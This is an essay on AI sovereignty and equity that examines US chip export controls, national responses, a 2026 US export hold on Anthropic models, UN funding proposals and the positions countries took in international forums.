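- **The right to regulate AI at home.** A state decides which AI systems people may sell and use on its territory. The EU did this with its AI Act, and in 2026 it postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Brookings reports, without needing another government's consent.
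- **Equal standing when states make international rules.** Each state has the same formal say, as in the UN General Assembly.
- **Control over the infrastructure a country depends on.** No outsider can withhold or switch off the chips, data centres and models that its banks, hospitals and ministries use.

Supplier states claim that a state may decide what leaves its territory. World Trade Organization rules limit export bans but make an exception for a member's essential security interests.

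A state can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading chips but has no seat at the UN. Brazil has a UN seat, was a guest at the 2026 G7 summit and helped found WAICO, yet its companies now need American permission to buy advanced chips.

### Where the claims conflict

Equal standing can reduce a state's freedom to regulate at home. If a world body made binding rules by majority vote, every member would have an equal say, but any member could be bound by rules it voted against.

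A buyer's claim to control its infrastructure conflicts with a supplier's claim to refuse sales, because the buyer can be sure of its supply only if the supplier gives up the freedom to refuse. Many buyers make the supplier's claim for their own goods. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it domestically, and kept the ban after a World Trade Organization panel ruled against it in 2022. Indonesia can hardly deny that the United States may withhold chips, but it can object to how far the United States takes the claim.

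The claim is strongest for goods on the supplier's own soil. A chip that goes from a Taiwanese factory to a Thai data centre never enters the United States, so Washington bases its authority on the origin of the technology. The November 2026 rule goes further by restricting whom a foreign data centre may serve with chips it already has.

European governments resisted a similar extension in 1982, when the Reagan administration told foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies not to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this broke international law. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors anyway, and Washington lifted the measures that November.

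France could do this because the compressors were already in France. Malaysia could order a data centre to ignore BIS, but it couldn't make Nvidia send the next shipment. A government that lacks control over its infrastructure may find it hard to use its right to regulate.

### How the five countries replied

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, replied the day after Washington announced the November rule. He said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but that it could facilitate American checks on companies there and would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to get round the controls (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

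Singapore can facilitate American checks without enforcing American law. American officials have no authority to enter a building in Singapore, so they need the government's consent, which it gave in June 2025 for an inspection of Megaspeed. Singapore's police and customs had already begun their own investigation under Singaporean law. It is less clear what the government could do to a company that had broken only American law.

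Wong also conceded something Singapore could spare. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there, because most went straight to other countries. Wong expected to manage any loss of that trade and worried more about the chips companies use in Singapore. Two ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), and on 17 November a Singaporean minister agreed with Jeffrey Kessler of BIS to work on practical arrangements. Singapore thus defended its legal authority at home and its supply of chips, but had no say in writing the rule.

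Malaysia had started to tighten its own law before the November rule. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export AI chips of American origin. On 12 November 2026, while the country faced new scrutiny over diversion, its trade minister said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Malaysia's lawmakers would pass such a law and could repeal it, so the country would keep its right to regulate, even though American pressure helps to explain why it is acting now.

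The minister then told data-centre operators to comply with the November rule, AsiaOne reported. The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). But on 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms and rejected limits on other investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

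Anwar accepted the rule as it applies to American companies, which it largely exempts. Malaysia can still give a Chinese or Japanese investor land, electricity and a building permit, but it can't promise the chips.

Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Earlier in 2026, its officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI requested, and found server racks with no AI chips in them.

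Brazil's government said it was assessing the effects of the US chip restrictions (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). It has some reason to feel aggrieved, because BIS named no Brazilian company and gave no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, 2026).

In these replies, none of the five countries denies that the United States has the right to refuse to sell chips. They may agree with the supplier's claim, but they also want the chips and had good reason to be polite.

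### One data centre, three governments

Liu and Turobov distinguish between where a supplier has its headquarters and where production or operations are located. Swiss companies supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, but only one element is produced or operated in Switzerland. A government may have some influence through either link.

Suppose a Japanese company owns a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and wants to fill it with Nvidia chips. Malaysia is the production territory and Japan the headquarters territory, but the company needs a licence from the United States.

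| Government | Its link to the data centre | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The site | Inspect or close it, set rules for its data, tax it | Supply replacement chips |
| Japan | The owner's headquarters | Regulate the parent company | Waive the American licence |
| United States | The technology in the chips | Refuse chips, restrict large Chinese customers | Enter the site without Malaysia's consent |

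The American power in this example comes from chip design, another part of the supply chain, where American companies lead. A country can therefore have a large data-centre industry and still have little control over it.

Brazil's planned public supercomputer raises the same problem with a government as the buyer. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing intends to spend about R$1 billion on the project, which could need thousands of AI chips. Queiroz notes that BIS does not distinguish between public and private buyers, so Brazil could approve the budget, choose a supplier and still have to wait for US approval.

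If an American company owned the machine and rented it to the laboratory, the new requirement for Brazil wouldn't apply. Brazil would probably get its computing power sooner but would have less control over it. The exemption for American companies therefore gives buyers a reason to give up the control that a public supercomputer is supposed to provide.

### The hold on Fable 5

The United States can withdraw access to models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that the controls covered every place outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export.

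An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get round its safeguards. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Within days Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 entirely (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)), so Americans lost it too. One likely reason is that a company can't easily check every user's citizenship.

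The hold went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had restricted copies of model weights but let people abroad use American models over the internet. It also took effect much faster than a chip control could, because a data centre keeps the chips it already has when a government stops new shipments, while a hospital that relies on a remote model can lose access overnight.

The security argument for the hold was serious, since a model with broken safeguards could help attackers anywhere. But an American criminal could misuse it as easily as a foreign one, so a restriction on foreigners fit the danger poorly. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary government access to new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Export law may have been the quickest way to stop a release that Anthropic had refused to pause. If so, foreign users lost access because of a dispute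 over American domestic policy.

*US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that a complete cutoff of foreigners is hard to enforce and that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway. At the G7 summit that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. His proposal would apply the idea behind trust tiers to models, and a country's access would again depend on American approval.

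The cutoff was probably short, since a successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by early September, but the damage to trust may last longer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

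That quotation is from Kerry (2026), *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic, and sees a parallel. European governments also looked for alternatives to American technology then, and the EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States.

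The parallel also suggests that anger doesn't easily lead to independence. More than a decade after Snowden's disclosures, three American companies still held about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

### Joining rival groups

Some governments have tried to protect themselves by joining several initiatives at once. Kazakhstan became a Pax Silica partner in June 2026 and a founding member of WAICO in July. At the WAICO launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host the organisation's Central Asian office and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. Kazakhstan is also represented on the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political leaders and company heads that the ITU set up.

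These memberships are compatible because they demand little. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and WAICO has not started work. Kazakhstan hears from both sides and can use each side's interest in bargaining with the other. The memberships could conflict if Pax Silica required members to remove Chinese equipment, or if WAICO adopted technical standards that American suppliers refused to support.

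Neither membership has given Kazakhstan a right to chips. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send it the most advanced chips, because it is on one of the lists BIS keeps for security reasons. Brazil and Indonesia, both WAICO founders, are in a similar position. Even if WAICO gave every member an equal vote, those votes would not affect an American licence. Equal standing gives a country control over its infrastructure only if the body it votes in also controls the supply of chips.

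### Whether sovereign AI on imported chips is sovereign

"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country builds or runs at home, using its own data and staff, under its own law. Kerry reports that some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 such projects. Nearly all of these projects must import their most important parts. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries.

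A project of this kind strengthens a country's right to regulate, but only to a limited extent. Any country can pass a law on AI without owning a data centre, but the law is easier to enforce when the operator is a local company that must obey local courts. Ownership also matters for privacy, because a 2018 American law lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft manager told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never hand over French data without France's consent.

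Sovereign AI does almost nothing to give a country equal standing. A country that runs its own systems may send better-informed diplomats to Geneva, but it still has one vote. To get the chips, it may also have to accept conditions it had no part in writing.

Control over infrastructure built with imported chips mostly gives a country time if its supplier stops selling. Suppose a country has 50,000 imported chips of evenly spread ages, and each chip lasts five years. It needs 10,000 replacements a year. Without them, it would still have 40,000 chips after one year and 30,000 after two, although they would fall further behind the newest ones. A country that rented all its AI from abroad could lose access the next day. The extra time is worth having because two years is long enough to negotiate or find another supplier, but the country would still depend on foreign suppliers.

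Chinese open-weight models give better protection against a cutoff. Nobody can withdraw a model from a university that has downloaded it, and CEPA notes that Chinese systems are beyond the reach of American export controls. But Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing later versions. A downloaded model may also reflect Chinese censorship or contain hard-to-find weaknesses, and CEPA says many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The university can test and retrain its copy, which it can't do with a closed American model.

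Chinese chips would replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, which has claimed similar powers over foreign goods that contain its rare earths. Brazil may soon have some experience with both countries' chips. Serpro, the federal government's technology company, has finished testing Huawei equipment and is negotiating to install it in federal systems, according to *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial* (Machado da Costa, 2026). The report appeared less than three weeks after the November rule, so the tests may well have begun before the rule.

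A country with both American and Chinese suppliers is safer than a country with only one, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut it off at the same time. But buying from one can endanger supply from the other. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved companies to end their dependence on advanced Chinese chips. If Washington revived that condition, a buyer might have to choose between the two suppliers.

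### Managing dependence

Sovereign states normally depend on foreign suppliers. Japan, for example, imports almost all its oil. Kerry and colleagues argue that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means building at home where useful and feasible and managing the remaining dependence. On this view, a government should worry less about whether it imports chips than about how much damage a supplier could do and how quickly the government could switch to another.

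A ministry could use a contract to secure six months' notice before a provider withdraws a model, or to have a copy of the weights held locally and released if the service stops. These terms would protect it against a provider's commercial decision to withdraw but not against a change in export law, since contracts generally excuse a company from doing what its government forbids. For example, Anthropic could not have promised foreign customers access to Fable 5 in defiance of the Commerce Department.

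An agreement between governments, like the one the Emirates negotiated, at least involves the people who decide on licences. A later administration can still abandon it, so it is most reliable when both sides would lose by ending it. The Netherlands has that kind of protection because American chip companies need ASML's machines. Malaysia has some too, because it has many factories that package and test chips. But American companies own several of them, and closing them would put Malaysians out of work.

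Buying from several suppliers is easier for models than for chips. A bank can test two or three models in advance and switch between them within days, though this requires extra staff and testing. It can't switch away from Nvidia servers that way, because its software may not run well on Huawei's chips and Huawei has few to spare.

Kerry also wants the United States to review leading models with trusted partners in the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes. Those partners could object before Washington imposed another hold. Kenya isn't in the G7 and has little that American chip companies need, so its best protection for now is to keep more than one model ready to use.

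## Equity: a fair share of what

A country can protect its supply of AI against a cutoff and still have very little AI. People who want a fairer distribution may have any of four things in mind:

- **Chips.** A country has computing power of its own, or at least can buy it.
- **The use of finished models.** Doctors, teachers and businesses can use good AI systems at a price they can pay, wherever the chips are.
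- **The skills and institutions to govern AI.** A country has engineers who can test a model, officials who can regulate it and courts that can deal with the harm it causes.
- **The income AI produces.** Profits, wages and taxes reach people outside the few countries whose companies build frontier AI.

A policy can spread one of these more widely without spreading the others. Malaysia's data-centre boom brought in many chips, but a good share of them serve Chinese companies rather than Malaysians. If an American developer gave every Kenyan free use of its best model, Kenya would get much more use of AI but no more chips.

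Kenya could even lose income if companies in Nairobi replaced their bookkeepers with a foreign model, because money that now pays local wages would go abroad. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also notes that governments that rely on taxing labour could lose revenue if AI moves production from workers to capital that a few firms and countries own. A tax on AI profits for the benefit of poorer countries would address this without relocating any chips.

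### How concentrated computing power is

The panel's figures cover the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers (clusters of AI chips) in 2025. The United States had 75% of their computing power, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. Per person, the United States had about 20 times as much as China and 140 times as much as the rest of the world.

The gap in models is smaller. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025 (55% of the total), Chinese institutions 35, and all others 13.

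The computing figures cover only known clusters. Epoch AI published the same percentages in 2025 for a dataset of about 500 systems, and estimated that these held only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. If Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, China's true share is higher than the figures indicate.

The figures also assign computing power to countries by location, so a data centre in Johor counts as Malaysian even if an American company owns it and a Chinese company rents it. The remaining 10% groups Japan and the United Arab Emirates with Chad and Haiti, which may have almost no computing power.

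Figures for computing power by country are a poor guide to who uses AI, because a nurse in Nairobi who asks an American model a question uses computing power that counts as American. The figures also don't measure skills, institutions or income.

### Influence over how AI develops

The panel argues that the AI divide is about a country's capacity to influence AI development as well as its access to AI. That capacity includes infrastructure, talent and a government that understands AI well enough to guide it. A country that relies on foreign models and data centres may gain access while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit".

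Models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training text. The panel notes that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, so safeguards designed around English and credit cards could miss it. Kenyans with access to such a model still can't correct the fault.

A Kenyan team that tested models in Swahili could show developers where the models fail, and the government could refuse to buy a model until its developer fixed it. In November 2026 the panel published a brief on the value of such tests, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Over 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages already have the foundations needed for AI systems to include them.

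This kind of influence doesn't depend on a vote in an international body, and wealth doesn't guarantee it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. No measure of influence is as simple as the 75% figure, which may be one reason debates about the divide so often return to chips.

### What the remedies cost and who controls them

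Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help countries with almost no AI capacity over two to four years. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", as quoted in Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

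Three billion dollars is a small sum for the task. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. An equal split would give each about $33 million, which would buy 1,100 H100 chips at $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or teachers. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has spent nearly $3 billion every year since 2002.

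Even $3 billion may be hard to raise. The United Nations report suggests large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report's precedent, a charge on airline tickets for global health, raised about $2.5 billion in nearly two decades.

Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the fund's steering committee, and independent experts would assess its investments. Recipients would have a say, but donors could stop giving. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for a move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). In November the fund was still a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the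 end of December.

The UN is also setting up a network of national centres that share training and knowledge. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July. The network needs much less money than the fund, and each government keeps control of its own centre. But a country with no experts to spare has little to contribute and may struggle to use what others offer.

A guarantee of access would be more ambitious. Brookings reports that Guterres called in Geneva for "locked-in access for developing countries". The text of his speech, the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, is less specific. In it, he asks governments to back a fund for "skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere". Eleven days later in Shanghai, he said that affordable computing power for developing countries "must be provided",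 according to the United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026). He did not say who must provide it, how much or at what price.

To guarantee poorer countries access to computing power, Nvidia could reserve part of its output for them, Washington could exempt their purchases from licensing, or a developer could promise not to cut them off. Covax, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought early supplies and India had halted exports. A guarantee of chips would have the same weakness if the states that control supply did not join.

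The 5,000 training places that CISS reports from WAICO's launch are more definite, but they amount to only about 38 for each of some 130 developing countries. Thirty-eight good engineers could transform a small ministry, but much depends on whether each place is a two-week course or a master's degree.

The American programme for exporting complete AI packages could deliver far more. But the companies selling them will look for customers who can pay, so the programme may suit Saudi Arabia much better than Malawi. Most of the profit will also return to the United States.

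Open-weight models reach the most people for the least money, since another download costs almost nothing, but they still need chips to run. Third World Network reports that two civil society coalitions object that even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting. The coalitions call for a public computing facility that researchers from developing countries could use.

| Remedy | Cost | Scale | Who controls it | What it mainly shares |
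|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | $1–3 billion to start, from voluntary donors | The least prepared countries | Donors, UN agencies and recipients | Skills, with some chips and use |
| UN network of centres | Low | More than 20 countries so far | Each government runs its centre | Skills |
| Guaranteed access | Depends on the terms | Potentially every developing country | Whoever supplies the chips or models | Chips or use |
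| WAICO's training places | Probably modest | 5,000 people | WAICO or China | Skills |
| US export packages | Buyers pay, with US loans and guarantees | Countries that can afford them | US government and companies | Chips and use |
| Open-weight models | Free to download, but not to run | Anyone with enough chips | Developers choose what to publish; users control their copies | Use |

None of these remedies does much to share income. The fund would transfer some money, but $3 billion is only 0.6% of the roughly $500 billion that Guterres says private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025.

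### Why poorer countries might be owed a share

Arguments from need start with what AI can do for people who lack a doctor or a good school. The panel describes an Indian programme that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. On this argument, people in need have a strong claim to useful services, but not to chips in particular. If a country's patients need nurses more than software, the same argument supports paying for nurses.

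Equal opportunity is a better reason to share chips and training. A gifted programmer in Lagos may have no chance to do research that a less gifted one in London can do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is unjust. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that principles of fair distribution apply across borders because countries trade and cooperate so much. David Miller has replied that countries value different things, so opportunities can't be compared on a common scale. Miller's reply applies less to AI research than to opportunity in general, since researchers in Lagos and London often want the same chips for the same experiments.

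Countries that share the risks of frontier AI have a case for compensation. Barbados gets little of the profit, but an AI agent could attack its banks. At a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a buyer's right to shut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

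Under ordinary principles of liability, a company pays for damage it has caused. Payments to everyone who faces a risk are harder to justify, because almost every technology puts strangers at some risk. But a country that cannot afford cyber defence is in greater danger from the same model than one that can, which is a good reason to help pay for that defence.

In Shanghai, Guterres warned against repeating "the historical injustices of the past" in new technologies. Colonial rule left many countries with few universities and little industry, which makes it harder for them to build AI now. There are newer grievances too. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text to help make OpenAI's systems safer.

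The argument from colonial history explains why some countries start behind, but it doesn't clearly show who should pay. Nvidia did not colonise any country, and Taiwan and South Korea were themselves colonies. Wealthy former colonial powers such as Britain and France have a clearer debt, but they don't control most of the chips. Underpaid data labellers have a much more direct claim against the companies that profited from their work.

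Countries can use what they contribute to bargain for a share of the benefits, which diplomats call benefit sharing. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a bird flu virus because companies abroad were turning such samples into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, members of the World Health Organization agreed on a framework in which manufacturers that receive samples commit to supplying vaccines or other help. Countries contribute text, languages and labelling work to AI, but they have less to bargain with because developers have already copied most of the text. They may have more bargaining power over data that developers still lack, such as recordings of rarely written languages.

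### Who paid, what else the money could buy and who might misuse it

Developers and their investors can reply that they took the risk and paid the costs, and that they might build less if governments forced them to give away the results. This objection is strong for chips, because a chip that goes to Ghana can't also go to a paying customer in Texas. It is weaker for a finished model, because another country can use a copy without depriving anyone of the original, although somebody has to pay for the chips that run it. Developers also trained their models on text that millions of people wrote without payment.

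Licensing could protect much of the incentive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests patent pools and open licences with safeguards. The Medicines Patent Pool, founded in 2010, lets manufacturers make cheap versions of HIV drugs for poorer countries while the patent holders keep their main markets. An AI developer could similarly license last year's model cheaply in Malawi and lose almost no revenue.

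Critics also ask whether chips are the best use of scarce funds. Five thousand H100s cost about $150 million. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $150 million could save 30,000 lives, although the programmes might not be able to spend that much in one country. A finance minister would need very good evidence that chips would do more good.

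More access doesn't always help either. The panel cites a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints and guided students through the steps raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm on the later test. Aneja and Gupta object more broadly to treating limited access as a deficit, because this distracts from whether AI works in development projects and who profits from it.

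Wider access could also spread danger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that its developer can't see or stop misuse. The company that runs a hosted model can block a suspicious customer. But a poor country without access to good models can't use them to find flaws in its hospitals' software. Training people to test and defend systems adds much less danger than publishing another model, so this objection hardly applies to sharing skills.

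### 5,000 chips or subsidised use of foreign models

Suppose a country of 20 million people has $50 million a year to spend on AI for five years. It could spend the whole $250 million on 5,000 H100s ($150 million), a building, networks and storage ($50 million), and electricity and staff ($10 million a year).

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could produce about 86 million answers a day from the hypothetical trillion-parameter model described earlier, or about four per person. The alternative is to buy answers from a foreign provider and pay only for what people use. If a thousand answers cost $3, the comparison depends on demand:

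| Answers a day | Yearly cost with the country's own chips | Yearly cost of foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $50 million | $5.5 million |
| 46 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 86 million | $50 million | $94 million |

The chips are cheaper than the foreign models only if people use more than about half of the chips' capacity. As long as a donor paid half the provider's price, the foreign models would be cheaper for the country even if the chips were fully used.

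Demand may be far below that level. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports an estimate that all of Africa needs 2.5 million hours of chip time a year. About 285 chips running continuously would supply that, and 5,000 would supply more than 17 times as much. The estimate probably reflects what researchers and companies are ready to use now, and demand could grow quickly. For example, if programmers in the country gave AI agents 46,000 tasks of a million tokens each per day, that would be enough to make the chips the cheaper choice.

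The two options differ in more than cost. With its own chips, the country could train engineers on real equipment and would have more control over its data and supply, but it would have to rely on open-weight models and might need an American licence. With foreign models, people could start within weeks and use the best systems available. Most of the money would go abroad either way, to Nvidia or the model provider.

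A mixture looks better than either option alone for a country with low demand. The country could buy 500 chips for a little over $5 million a year, including their share of the other costs. Those chips could run 27 compressed copies of Kimi K3, enough for sensitive records and university research. Ten million answers a day from a foreign provider would cost another $11 million. That would leave more than $30 million a year for training, for testing models in local languages, and for the clinics and schools that would use the answers. The United Nations report suggests that a little local computing power combined with cloud services may be the most viable start for the least prepared countries.

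Neighbouring countries could also share the 5,000 chips. Participants in the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Ten countries with modest demand could together keep busy the chips that would sit mostly idle in any one of them, and each would pay only $5 million a year. But nine of them would depend on the country hosting the chips, whose government could seize the chips or cut off its neighbours in a dispute.

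## How international forums weigh the three claims

On the afternoon of 24 September 2025, ministers and heads of government debated AI in the UN Security Council. Unlike the Global Dialogue, the Council may discuss military uses, so speakers could argue for security, sovereignty and equity in one meeting.

### The Security Council debate

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, spoke for the United States. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It*. He also called concern about social equity and existential risk "ideological fixations". CSIS noted that the United States was alone in opposing multilateral governance.

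Kratsios supported a limited form of sovereignty, offering to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure. A partner that accepted would keep its right to regulate AI at home, but would not gain an equal say in international rules and would still depend on Washington for replacement chips.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" and "high fences around a small yard". The second phrase mocks the Biden administration's description of its export controls as a small yard with a high fence. The next day, when the UN launched the Global Dialogue, Ma put "sovereign equality" first among five principles and urged governments to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Two weeks later, China's Commerce Ministry announced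 its own controls on foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths.

Iraq's delegation also spoke at the launch for the Group of 77, which represents more than 130 developing countries and usually speaks jointly with China. The Group of 77 (2025) asked for training, affordable finance, technology transfer and fairer access to data. A month earlier, when the General Assembly created the Dialogue, the group had named national sovereignty and equity among its principles and put capacity-building "first and foremost" among its priorities (Group of 77, 2025). Neither statement mentions security, chips or export controls, although technology transfer could include chips. Ma, by contrast, attacked the barriers directly.

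Several African speakers in the Council linked equity to power. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister said Africa had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else.

The foreign ministers of Belarus and Ukraine disagreed about whether anyone should restrict access to AI. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* records the Belarusian minister accusing the West of drawing a new silicon curtain between itself and most of the world. The Ukrainian minister feared that Russia would share its battlefield experience of AI with North Korea or Iran. He also pointed out that AI crosses borders far more easily than weapons of mass destruction. His fear supports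 restrictions on who gets AI, but his point about borders suggests that AI would get past many of them.

The Council could hardly have settled any of this, because the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

### Four texts and their signatories

A speech commits a government to very little. A text it signs with others is slightly better evidence of what it will accept, even if the text, like these four, has no legal force.

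| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes | Equity |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Equity |
| Pax Silica summit statement, June 2026 | 35 economies | Yes | No | Growth and economic security |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six to nine governments, nine or ten companies | No | No | Security |

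France hosted the first of these summits, the AI Action Summit. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists wider access to AI first among its priorities, to reduce digital divides. On sovereignty, the signatories accepted that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies". On security, they praised earlier summits on AI safety and promised to keep working on risks to reliable information. The statement does not mention hostile states, and a note at the top limits it to civil uses. Britain did not sign, partly because the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to a government spokesperson quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

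A year later in New Delhi, governments that often oppose one another endorsed the same declaration. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran, along with the EU and a UN fund for farming. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The signatories recognised the importance of affordable AI resources for "all countries" and agreed to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". In the passage on security, which is about the security of AI systems, they favoured technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. They did not mention hostile states or loss of control over AI, and they promised no money.

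They also avoided obligations. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of fewer than a thousand words. Most of the summit's initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI, appear after the phrase "take note of", which diplomats use to acknowledge a document without endorsing it. American officials could therefore sign without changing their policy. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios used the same summit to reject global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

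The Pax Silica statement came out of a US State Department summit in June. The signatories favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In the text, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, security means economic security and dependable suppliers. At the summit, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, similarly described AI's dangers as threats to "critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

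The Pax Silica statement does not mention sovereignty, the AI divide or the safety of frontier models. Its closest references to equity are a promise of prosperity for the signatories' own economies and a plan to "expand access to AI compute" through joint investment. Bean acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call Pax Silica as a whole non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. It also does not include Canada or Mexico.

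President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign.

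Security takes up most of the Paris Call. The signatories want common methods for testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether people could lose control of it. Developers promised to build ways to shut down the models they run. Sovereignty appears as the right to regulate at home. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance.

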